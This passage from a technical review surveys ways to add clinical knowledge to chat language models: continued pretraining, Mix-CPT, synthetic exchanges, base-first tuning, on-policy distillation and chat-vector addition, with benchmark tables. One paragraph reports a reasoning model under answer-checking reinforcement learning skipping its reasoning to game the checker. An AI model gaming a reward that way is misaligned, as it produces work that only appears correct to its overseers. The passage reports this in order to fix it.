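The most likely explanation is that this run moved the weights too far. Full training can change every weight in the network, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter restricts the possible changes. LoRA doesn't always prevent the problem, as Li and Lee's run at a high learning rate showed. Zhang and colleagues chose learning rates case by case, from ranges whose highest value is a hundred times the lowest, so an unlucky choice could explain the collapse. Repeating the run at several lower rates would show whether the format of the text matters when the updates are smaller.

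The same caution applies to the runs that did no harm. Qwen's score on RepliQA went from 28.73 to 28.8 after full next-token training, but the learning rate was at most one ten-millionth, so the model may have avoided damage because it barely changed.

The dialogue format alone does not protect a model either. Llama's score with LoRA fell from 34.7 to 28.1 after the masked-token exercise, possibly because the exercise trained it to give one-token replies and the test required sentences. The team did not run IFEval, so its evidence about instruction-following is indirect.

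For the hospital, the cheapest next experiment is therefore to train on raw text with LoRA at a few learning rates and score each resulting model on both IFEval and clinical questions. If the model keeps its chat behaviour while its clinical knowledge improves, converting the text to dialogue may be unnecessary.

### Mix-CPT: knowledge first, format afterwards

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, follow the base-first order, starting from base models. They leave the domain documents as they are and mix in about 326,000 general instruction examples and the preferred responses from 64,000 preference pairs. They strip the chat template from these examples, so each becomes a question followed by an answer in plain text. The model learns how to use knowledge from these general questions while it learns the domain material. It learns the chat format afterwards, from 10,000 instruction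 examples and 10,000 preference pairs that it has already seen as plain text.

A second component limits forgetting by using the original model as a teacher. At each position, the original model scores every possible next token. If the highest-scoring token is not the one in the document, the method swaps the scores of those two tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the guideline has "4" after "the usual maximum dose for an adult is", but the original model gives "3" a probability of 60%, "4" 30% and everything else 10%. After the swap, the teacher's distribution has "4" at 60% and "3" at 30%, whereas the target in ordinary training would be 100% for "4".

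With $p_t$ for the current model's distribution at position $t$ and $\tilde q_t$ for the swapped one, the training loss is in essence

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{\tilde q_t(v)}.$$

The second term grows as the current model departs from the teacher. When the original model already ranked the right token highest, no swap takes place, and the term only discourages change. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the ordinary next-token loss still had most of the weight.

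Training the Qwen2-7B base model on raw Python code lowered its score on coding tests from 60.0 to 41.9. Mixing in the instruction data raised it to 58.5, and adding the teacher term raised it to 60.2, so most of the recovery came from the data. The teacher term helped more with general knowledge in Llama 3 8B, whose English exam score after code training was 46.3 without it and 51.6 with it.

The team also trained Llama 3 8B on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The first three rows are medical tasks, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

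| Test | Original base model | Raw text only | Mix-CPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role of each sentence in an abstract | 73.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| PubMedQA, questions on research papers | 59.8 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| Whether two medical questions match | 66.2 | 55.4 | 79.2 |
| MATH | 18.0 | 5.9 | 16.6 |

Training on raw medical text made the model worse at all three medical tasks. Mix-CPT improved its scores on two of them, but those on the sentence-role task and MATH did not fully recover.

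The advantage narrows in the finished chat models. With Llama 3 8B, Mix-CPT beat the conventional sequence of domain text, instruction tuning and preference training by 4.9 points on Wikipedia questions and 0.9 on code, and tied with it on mathematics. Meta's own chat model, with no extra domain training, scored more than ten points higher than Mix-CPT in all three domains.

The teacher term could in principle protect a chat model too, with the original chat model as the teacher, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. On raw clinical notes, this teacher would preserve the chat model's predictions of how notes continue, but might not preserve how it replies to users.

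### What it costs to have a model write the exchanges

Search patterns take little compute but are crude, so later projects mostly use a language model to write the exercises. In *DACIP-RC*, Khasanova, Saini and colleagues (2025) did this for business calls at Dialpad, a telephone software company. They wrote 41 prompt templates and used them with GPT-4o-mini to produce over 26 million training examples from anonymised transcripts. They report a total of roughly 25 billion tokens, although their averages imply about 40 billion. They trained on 64 H100 GPUs.

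The loss is computed only on the responses, which make up about 7% of the tokens in these examples. When the team trained on the same data with the loss on every token, the average score on its internal tasks was 18.5. The paper compares this with 29.1, the score of the model that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The run from the base model looks like the fairer comparison, and it scored 27.6, still nine points higher. Training on a transcript therefore seems to hurt performance even when exercises accompany it.

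The untrained Instruct model scored 18.1 on the same tasks, so starting from a chat model worked at least as well as starting from the base. However, the tests involve writing call summaries and action items, much like the training exercises. The Instruct model gained quickly and then hardly improved with more data, which is consistent with it learning the format of the tasks more than new facts.

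Learning facts may take far more generated text. *SPA* (2026), a study of adding knowledge through synthetic data, generates 455 million tokens in one experiment, about 350 times the size of the source. At that ratio, the hospital's three billion tokens would become more than a trillion. Even three 150-token exchanges for every 1,000 tokens of archive would require about 1.35 billion generated tokens. The hospital could use the higher ratio only for its guidelines and leave out most of the letters. It would also have to generate the exchanges on its own machines or anonymise the records first, as Dialpad did.

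In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) reduce the compute needed for generation. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to produce examples, then trained models of one and three billion parameters to generate most of the data. The generator marks the start and end of a passage to copy, and a program pastes it in, so the model doesn't have to generate the passage word by word. At least 80% of each answer must come from the source document, and a separate judge model discards weak pairs. The team trained models from scratch on the resulting data, so its experiments do not test whether an existing chat model would keep its behaviour.

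Copying also limits invented facts, but the copied text may not properly answer the question. A generator might write a question about the maximum paracetamol dose for an adult weighing 45 kg, then copy the guideline's first sentence as the answer and leave out the warning about low body weight. Because the loss is computed on the response, the model would be trained to repeat that mistake. Clinicians would have to check a sample of exchanges, especially those about doses and exceptions.

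Training on correct answers can still harm a chat model if their wording differs from what the model would write. *MixSD* (2026) links forgetting to targets written by humans or other systems, and has the model help write its own. It combines the model's predictions with and without the new fact in context, so the text stays closer to what the model would naturally produce. *DKL* (2026) also aims to add documents to an instruction-tuned model without repeating instruction tuning, and reports better results than fine-tuning on synthetic questions or adding a chat delta, with much less synthetic data.

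Most of this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and IKnow's models have at most three billion. The evidence also doesn't cover refusals, since IKnow, Mix-CPT and DACIP-RC don't report any safety tests. A converted archive could contain millions of requests that the model answers and none that it refuses.

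## Instruction tuning after the domain training

A base model has no chat behaviour to damage, so a team that starts from one can train it on documents without reformatting them. The team then has to do the alignment training itself. At least one team has matched the developer's chat model in conversation this way, though its model has less knowledge outside its field.

### Training the base model on the archive

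The hospital should test several base models on clinical questions before training any of them. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) built its astronomy assistant on Llama 3.1 8B partly because that model already recalled more astronomy than others of its size, including some specialised in astronomy. A recent general model can be a better starting point than an older one with domain training.

It also helps if the developer has released the matching chat model. The base-first order doesn't require one, but the hospital can compare its finished assistant with the chat model, use that model to write training replies, or add the chat delta instead of instruction tuning.

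The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Developers usually lower it to a small fraction of its peak by the end of base training, so a team has to raise it again for the domain text. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.1-billion-parameter model learned medicine best at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A 3-billion-parameter model did best at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its scores fell at the higher rate. They also used the lower rate for their 8-billion-parameter model.

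Guo and colleagues also found that domain training can make a base model worse before improving it. They trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every five billion. Its average score on four medical tests dropped over the first five billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. The model got steadily better at predicting medical Wikipedia articles throughout the run, so it was learning medicine even while its test scores fell. They attribute the dip to early damage to general abilities such as following the instructions in a question. The hospital's archive has only three billion tokens, so a single pass over it could end near the low point of a similar dip.

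To address this, they selected a smaller amount of closely relevant text and trained on it several times, mixed with general text. They picked the five billion tokens that looked most like medical Wikipedia and made four passes over them. About 18% of the mixture came from non-web sources in the proportions of the original Llama recipe, and they drew a new sample for each pass.

| Further training of OpenLlama-3B | Tokens processed | Average medical score |
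| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| Medical text, one pass | 50B | 37.4 |
| Medical text with 5B tokens of replay | 50B | 37.5 |
| Medical text with 10B tokens of replay | 50B | 39.5 |
| Medical text with 15B tokens of replay | 50B | 38.7 |
| Selected text and general mixture, four passes | 20B | 40.7 |

Replay improved the medical scores as well as protecting general ability, and the best run used less than half the compute of the others. With only one billion selected tokens, however, the scores started well but dropped quickly in later passes because the model overfitted. Four passes over the hospital's archive would be a reasonable first attempt, with a check after each one.

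When Guo and colleagues applied the same recipe to a stronger base model, Llama 3 8B, its average medical score fell slightly, although it predicted medical text much better than before. They suspect the score fell because their general text didn't match Meta's unpublished training mixture. A hospital that saw the same drop would have to finish instruction tuning before it could tell whether the domain training had worked.

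Cleaning the text also matters. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) reduced four tebibytes of scraped pages to 25 gibibytes, or 5.1 billion tokens, for Cisco's cybersecurity model, Foundation-Sec-8B (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*). They removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information and used a small classifier to discard pages unrelated to cybersecurity. Removing duplicates would be especially useful for discharge letters, which repeat the same headers and disclaimers thousands of times.

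### Supplying what the chat model already had

The adapted base model now needs instruction data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a reasoning version of the Cisco model on about two million examples, with three passes over them. Just over a quarter of the examples concerned cybersecurity, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems. The rest covered instruction-following, chat, science and safety. A program built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the examples, so the team didn't need thousands of people to write them. The hospital could generate general conversations this way without sending any patient data to an outside company.

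A team could also download an open instruction set, which would teach the model conversation but very little about the team's field. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, looked for cybersecurity prompts in eight such collections. They estimate that Tülu 3, a widely used set of roughly 940,000 examples, contains about 13,000, or 1.4%. Cybersecurity prompts made up no more than 2% of any collection.

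Weerawardhena and colleagues try to teach security facts only in the domain training, citing earlier work suggesting that teaching new facts during instruction tuning makes a model more likely to invent things. They also found that large amounts of security data in the instruction mix made their security tests less informative. Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach and built their instruction data mainly from medical exam questions and labelling tasks.

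Ready-made specialist data can also contain benchmark questions. Primus-Reasoning, an open cybersecurity dataset, includes much of the CTIBench benchmark because its creators built it from CTIBench tasks. Weerawardhena and colleagues found 72% to 92% of two CTIBench test sets in it, depending on the detection method. A hospital that tuned its model on a similar medical dataset would get excellent exam scores that were poor evidence of the model's ability.

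The Cisco team used direct preference optimisation for preference training. It also had people compare outputs over several rounds and used the results to improve the preference data. This stage may suit the hospital better than writing instruction data, since a doctor can choose the better of two replies much faster than she can write one. The hospital also has to provide any refusal training, and has good reason to put it last so that no later stage can weaken it.

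For the reasoning model, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model generated five responses to each prompt, and the program marked each one right or wrong. Since the program checked only the final answer, the model learned to skip the reasoning, sometimes writing just "No" in its place. The team fixed this by penalising missing, very short or repetitive reasoning.

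Response length caused a second problem. If a batch contains a garbled response of 4,000 tokens and a good one of 200, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the garbled response twenty times the weight. Training became stable when the team averaged the loss within each response first, so that every response counted equally. Meta solved such problems for its own chat model, but a team that starts from the base model has to find and fix them itself.

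### Three specialist models and their general counterparts

In 2023, Nvidia used the base-first order to build ChipNeMo, its chip-design assistant, from Llama 2 base models. Three later models, all built on Meta's Llama 3 family, can each be compared with the chat model Meta made from the same base.

Llama-3-Physician, the medical model Guo and colleagues built, is the closest to what the hospital wants. After the domain training, they tuned it for three passes on seven medical datasets and a general instruction set called Airoboros. The medical datasets contain about 534,000 examples before filtering. The table compares the tuned model with Meta's chat model.

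| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama-3-Physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 57.1 | 80.2 |
| MedQA, US medical licensing exam | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| PubMedQA, questions on research papers | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 68.5 | 74.1 |

Llama-3-Physician's whole advantage over Meta's chat model comes from MedMCQA. On the other three tests, it averages 72.1 and the chat model 72.3. On MMLU, the only one of the four tests that contributed no training questions to the instruction data, Llama-3-Physician scores two points lower, although the test is too small for that difference to mean much.

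Practice on MedMCQA questions doesn't fully explain the jump either. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on that exam's training questions, it scored 60.0. With a single pass over 50 billion medical tokens beforehand, it scored 61.8, and with their four-pass recipe, it scored 81.4. The four-pass recipe repeats a selection of the same web text, so it is hard to see why it would add almost twenty points on this exam and less than one on another medical exam. Some of the selected web pages may contain the exam's questions. The team removed overlapping questions from the instruction data, but that wouldn't remove copies from the web text.

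Guo and colleagues tested exam questions, classification, relation extraction, inference and summarisation, but not conversation, so the hospital can't judge from their results whether Llama-3-Physician is as good to talk to as Meta's chat model.

Weerawardhena and colleagues provide better evidence on this by comparing Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on both kinds of test. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges the tested model's replies to open-ended requests against a reference model's replies, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

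| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| Matching a vulnerability to its root cause | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| Predicting severity | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| CyberMetric, general security questions | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SecBench, general security questions | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SecEval, general security questions | 85.5 | 83.3 |
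| MMLU | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 81.7 |

On these measures, the base-first model matched the developer's chat model in conversation. The two-point difference on IFEval is close to what chance would produce, but the lead on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to explain that way. This result is not guaranteed, since two versions of Primus, another cybersecurity model built on Llama 3.1 8B, won only 11.5% and 16.1% of their AlpacaEval comparisons. Meta's 2024 chat model is also no longer a very demanding standard. In the same tests, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 4B won 42.5% with half as many parameters.

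Cisco's finished chat model has less general knowledge than Meta's, and most of the gap probably came from the alignment training, not the domain training. Kassianik and colleagues measured MMLU scores of 61.7 for Meta's base model and 59.3 for their own after domain training, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap between the two finished chat models is 7.7 points. The prompts may differ between the two reports, but each comparison uses the same test for both models. Meta's alignment training seems to have improved its model's exam performance in a way that Cisco's smaller effort did not. The hospital should expect a similar shortfall even if its domain training goes perfectly.

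AstroSage-70B is a much larger example. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3.1 70B base model for 2.5 passes over a collection that included about 250,000 research papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some textbooks. They added a new sample of general web text for each pass. This training took about 168,000 GPU-hours, and instruction tuning took another 43,000. The instruction data combined a large Nvidia collection, a general set called OpenHermes and the team's own astronomy questions, which made up between a fifth and a third of the total.

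The finished model answered 89.0% of 3,846 multiple-choice astronomy questions correctly, compared with 82.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The questions came from review articles the team had kept out of the training text. This is a larger and cleaner gain in domain knowledge than the medical model showed, but multiple-choice questions can't measure how well a model converses. After instruction tuning, de Haan and colleagues merged in Meta's chat model at a weight of 15% for its instruction-following and "conversational polish", so they evidently thought their own tuning could be improved in those areas.

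### Whether instruction tuning erases the new knowledge

Instruction tuning could damage the new domain knowledge. To test this, Weerawardhena and colleagues gave Foundation-Sec-8B and its instruction-tuned version the same security questions, each with five worked examples. The two models' scores differed negligibly on three benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to varied instruction data, and acknowledge that the result depends on how well each model follows the examples.

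The comparison between each Cisco model and its Meta counterpart is slightly less favourable. The table shows Cisco's lead over Meta in points, first for the base models and then for the chat models.

| Test | Lead before instruction tuning | Lead after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root causes | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| CyberMetric | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| SecBench | −1.2 | −3.8 |

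Cisco's model lost one to three points relative to Meta's on three of the four tests. This is consistent with the first result, because Cisco's model may have kept nearly all its security knowledge while alignment training made Meta's model better at answering exam questions. Cisco's lead grew on the root-cause test, probably because of a difference in answer format, since Meta's model scored lower on that test after alignment training than before.

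The risk to the domain knowledge depends on how much instruction tuning still has to change. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, derive a limit on the damage. Let $J_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on text that the model should still predict well, and $J_{\text{chat}}$ the loss on the instruction data. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla J_{\text{chat}}$. If $L$ limits how sharply $J_{\text{old}}$ can curve, the step raises it by at most

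$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla J_{\text{old}}, \nabla J_{\text{chat}}\rangle + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2.$$

When the learning rate is small enough, each step also lowers $J_{\text{chat}}$ by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \nabla J_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2$. The squared gradients therefore can't add up to more than $2/\eta$ times the total possible improvement on the instruction data. Summing over all the steps gives

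$$\Delta J_{\text{old}} \le -\eta \sum_k \langle \nabla J_{\text{old}}, \nabla J_{\text{chat}}\rangle_k + L\eta\,\bigl(J_{\text{chat}}^{\text{start}} - J_{\text{chat}}^{\text{min}}\bigr).$$

The first term is large when the instruction data and the old text pull the weights in opposite directions, and the second is large when the model starts far from the behaviour the instruction data requires. Liu and colleagues use general web text as the old text, but the same argument applies to clinical text. It suggests that a model which has already seen some requests and replies during its domain training would change less during instruction tuning, and so forget less. The two terms give only an upper limit on forgetting, though, and a model might forget far less.

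### Introducing the domain text gradually

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model does better when specialised text is introduced gradually. They trained small models (70 million to one billion parameters) on 128 billion tokens. In some runs, they began replacing part of the general web text with code early in training. In others, they used web text alone and then switched completely to code. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on Python. The table gives the losses for the 160-million-parameter model, where lower is better.

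| Training before the fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on general web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code, starting at 12.6B tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code, starting at 83B tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The gradual, mixed run was better at Python and retained general text better, even though it was trained on only about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with 45 billion for the other run. The pattern was the same for mathematics. However, the mixed run also started much earlier, so the comparison changes two things at once.

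Liu and colleagues also varied the starting point and the proportion of code separately. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it started early, but did substantially worse than one with 10% code when it started at 105 billion tokens. They suggest that the model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on. Their learning rate also fell throughout each run, which limited how much late code could change the weights. A hospital that raises the learning rate again might not face the same limit.

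The hospital can't add its archive to the early training of a finished base model, so only the advice about proportions applies. The hospital should mix general text into the archive instead of training on the archive alone, which is consistent with the replay results from OpenLlama-3B. However, Cisco's team trained exclusively on security text and lost only 2.4 points on MMLU, so switching completely doesn't always do serious harm.

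Adding general instruction examples at this stage may help less than the derivation suggests. When Liu and colleagues mixed in 5% of such examples from the FLAN collection, results after the later fine-tuning hardly improved on any task. Mix-CPT did benefit from instruction examples during domain training, but it used much larger models and tested knowledge of the domain.

### Repairing a chat model after domain training

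If the hospital has already trained a chat model on its archive, it may not have to start again from the base model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a repair that uses the original chat model as a teacher. The company trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model, on its internal documents and tested it with questions about them.

| Model | Questions on internal documents | IFEval |
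| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score by 40 points. The chat data consisted of the model's own replies to Tülu 3 prompts, generated before the domain training so that they matched its style. Replies from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the 8B model's behaviour less well. Mixing in at least 30% chat data prevented most of the damage, but no proportion kept the original IFEval score. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

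The most obvious repair is another round of instruction tuning. The hospital could have the original chat model answer thousands of general prompts, then train the damaged model on the replies. This would probably recover much of the lost IFEval score, but the same experiments suggest it would not recover all of it. Even training an undamaged chat model on only its own replies lowered its score.

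This is surprising, because training a model on its own output should not change it. When the token $x_t$ is sampled from the model itself, the gradient $p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = x_t]$ averages out to zero over many samples. Thinking Machines Lab suggests a possible explanation: a single batch contains only a few samples, so its gradient is never exactly zero and the weights move a little. The stored replies would then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and the difference would grow as training continues.

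Another problem is that training on stored replies teaches the damaged model to continue text that the original model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. If it has begun to write a list of exam questions after its answer, the stored replies contain no example of how to stop.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the damaged model write the replies and the original model grade them, one token at a time:

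1. Give the damaged model, called the student, a batch of general prompts. By default, Thinking Machines Lab uses 64 prompts and four replies to each.
2. Record the probability $p$ that the student gave to each token it wrote.
3. Run the original chat model, the teacher, over the same replies and record the probability $q$ that it gives to each of those tokens.
4. Reward every token with $\log q - \log p$, and update the student so that tokens with higher rewards become more likely.
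5. Generate new replies with the updated student and repeat.

On average, this reduces

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the student and the teacher agree completely. Mix-CPT's teacher term measures the same kind of difference, but on the words of the domain documents. Here the measurement takes place on the student's own replies, which is where the damage appears.

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol in one sentence, and the student answers correctly but then begins another exam question. If the student gave the first word of that question a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward is $\log(0.001/0.5)$, about −6.2. If the student gave the correct dose a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.85, the reward is only −0.06. Training therefore concentrates on the point where the reply went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement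 learning would give the whole reply a single score, which doesn't identify the part that caused the problem.

However, the teacher was never trained on the hospital's archive, so some prompts are dangerous. If a local protocol sets an unusual dose, the student might give it a probability of 0.9 and the teacher 0.05. The reward would be −2.9, and the training would remove the knowledge that the hospital wanted to add. Thinking Machines Lab used only general prompts from Tülu 3, unrelated to its documents. The share of correct answers about the documents even rose from 36% to 41%, presumably because the model had become better at answering questions.

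These figures are encouraging, but the repair is smaller than the method's reputation might suggest. Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training, and each score has a standard error of nearly two points if it counts whole prompts. The published results don't include a repair of the model that had fallen to 45%, the case that matters most to someone who has already trained on raw documents alone. The repaired model also had slightly less knowledge of the documents than the 45% model.

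The repair experiment used private documents and questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat it exactly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a broader study of the method, identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. A damaged chat model and its original should easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to apply to a repair, because the student once had all the teacher's abilities and only needs to recover them. Thinking Machines Lab's result suggests that this can work.

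The hospital could also try the method at the end of the base-first order. It would first tune its adapted base model on replies from the developer's chat model, since distillation can only strengthen good replies that the student already produces some of the time. It could then use the same chat model as the teacher. This would require general prompts but no human-written replies, which suits a hospital with no staff to write them. Thinking Machines Lab has done something similar in mathematics. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original base model, which reached the same level in about a seventh to a tenth of the steps. Its assistant experiment started from a chat model, so it is still unclear how well the method would teach conversation to a base model that has just been trained on three billion tokens of clinical text.

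## Adding the chat weight difference back to an adapted base model

Instruction tuning and distillation both require a second round of training after training on the domain text. The hospital could instead add the chat delta, $C = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$, to its adapted base model, which requires no further training and no written conversations. Several teams have built good conversational models this way, but scores on particular skills sometimes drop sharply while the average stays high.

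*RE-Adapt* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) traces the idea to task arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model on single tasks, subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights, and called the differences task vectors. Adding several vectors to the pretrained model improved it at several tasks, and subtracting one suppressed a behaviour. The vectors were almost perpendicular, so they interfered little. A chat weight difference covers many tasks at once, and *RE-Adapt* doesn't assume that it is perpendicular to the weight change from domain training.

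### The steps, and a model with three weights

1. Download the base and chat versions of the same model, and check that their weight arrays and vocabularies match.
2. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get $C$.
3. Train the base model on the domain text, which gives $W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}}$. If the training used LoRA, fold the adapter into the weights.
4. Add the delta, multiplied by a strength $\beta$ that is normally 1:

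$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}} + \beta C.$$

5. Run the new model with the chat model's template, and test it on conversations as well as domain questions.

An ordinary server can do the subtraction and addition, since an eight-billion-parameter checkpoint takes up only about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

The table works through the method for an imaginary model with three weights.

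| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Chat model | 0.60 | −1.20 | 1.70 |
| Chat delta $C$ | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Base model after domain training | 0.50 | −0.90 | 2.10 |
| Domain update $D_{\text{base}}$ | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Base model + $D_{\text{base}}$ + $C$ | 0.60 | −0.90 | 1.80 |

Adding the domain update to the chat model gives the same last row: 0.60, −1.20 + 0.30 and 1.70 + 0.10. In general,

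$$W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}} + C = W_{\text{chat}} + D_{\text{base}},$$

so at full strength it makes no difference whether the hospital adds chat behaviour to a medical model or medicine to a chat model (some researchers call the second version grafting). The hospital can therefore store its domain update and reuse it. If the developer releases a better chat model built on the same base, the hospital can add the old update to the new model without training on the archive again.

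Weights 1 and 2 cause no trouble because only one kind of training changed each of them. Alignment training lowered weight 3 by 0.30, but domain training raised it by 0.10, so the sum is 0.10 above the chat model's value. How much this matters depends on how sensitive the chat behaviour is to that weight.

### When addition approximates retraining

If the hospital instruction-tuned its adapted model instead, the training would respond to whatever the domain text had changed. The chat delta can't do this, because the developer's alignment training started from the original base model. The difference already appears in a single training step. Let $J$ be the loss on conversation data and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. A step with learning rate $\eta$ from the original base model changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla J(W_{\text{base}})$.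 From the adapted model, the same step is approximately

$$-\eta \nabla J(W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}}) \approx -\eta \nabla J(W_{\text{base}}) - \eta H D_{\text{base}}.$$

The last term corrects for the domain training, and the chat delta lacks it.

Suppose the conversation loss for weight 3 is $\frac{1}{2}(w - 1.70)^2$, which has a curvature of 1 and is lowest at the chat model's value of 1.70. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step from the base model's 2.00 lowers the weight by 0.030. A step from the adapted model's 2.10 lowers it by 0.040, and the extra 0.010 is the correction. After enough steps, retraining the adapted model would return the weight to 1.70, while adding the chat weight difference leaves it at 1.80.

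If the loss is quadratic, the same calculation covers any number of steps. In a direction with curvature $h$, $k$ steps of retraining remove this fraction of the domain update:

$$1 - (1 - \eta h)^k.$$

Where the curvature is close to zero, retraining leaves the domain update almost unchanged, so addition gives nearly the same result. Where the curvature is large, retraining removes nearly all of the update, while addition keeps it. Keeping the update may preserve more medical knowledge but can damage the chat behaviour.

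The size of the damage follows from the same approximation. If alignment training has reached a minimum of the conversation loss, the slope there is zero, and adding the domain update raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, D_{\text{base}}^\top H D_{\text{base}},$$

with $H$ now taken at the chat model. Doubling the domain update therefore quadruples the damage. All this is only a guide, since real losses aren't quadratic and reinforcement learning doesn't minimise a fixed loss on fixed data.

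Perpendicular updates are not necessarily safe to add, because the damage in the formula depends on $D_{\text{base}}^\top H D_{\text{base}}$, not on the angle between $D_{\text{base}}$ and $C$. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the weight difference for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was almost perpendicular to both Meta's chat delta and the difference for a medical Llama model. They suggest that such differences store separate information, but two random directions among billions of weights would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

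*GIFT* (Ruan, Du and colleagues) criticises transfer methods that leave the chat model out until the final merge. Its method uses the chat model to guide the adaptation, so the domain update can take chat behaviour into account.

### Where the addition should fail

Large domain updates are the most obvious danger. A high learning rate or many passes over the archive would increase $D_{\text{base}}$, and the damage would grow faster than the update. Replay should help if it keeps the model closer to its starting point. *DIPLomA* (Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi) uses replay when adapting a base model to a low-resource language, mixing English into a modest amount of new text before adding the delta.

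If the hospital adds drug names to the vocabulary as new tokens, the adapted model's input and output layers will have more rows than the chat delta, so the delta can't be added to them directly. The hospital could leave those layers out of the addition, but alignment training may have changed the rows for the chat template's markers, including the one that ends a reply. It would be safer to add the changes for every token that the two vocabularies share.

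Two models can also be incompatible even when their shapes are identical. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, so models trained from different random starting points may use the same positions for different purposes. One model's chat delta would then be close to noise when added to the other.

### Chat Vector: three billion tokens of Chinese

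Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tested the method with about as much text as the hospital has. They trained the Llama 2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and academic writing, then added Meta's chat delta. For comparison, they instruction-tuned the adapted model on about 80,000 Chinese exchanges written by GPT-4. They also trained Meta's chat model on the same Chinese text, then gave it the same instruction tuning.

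To test helpfulness, they translated the 80 open-ended questions of the Vicuna benchmark into Chinese and had GPT-4 score each reply out of 10. They ran the test with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They also ran it on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had adapted to Chinese.

| Training | Their model | Their model, system prompt | Chinese-LLaMA | Chinese-LLaMA, system prompt |
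| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, Chinese text, delta | 7.03 | 6.04 | 7.07 | 6.70 |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 | 7.58 | 7.47 |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, delta | 7.37 | 7.06 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| Chat, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 | – | – |
| Base, Chinese text, half delta | – | – | 4.61 | 5.06 |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, half delta | – | – | 7.89 | 8.02 |

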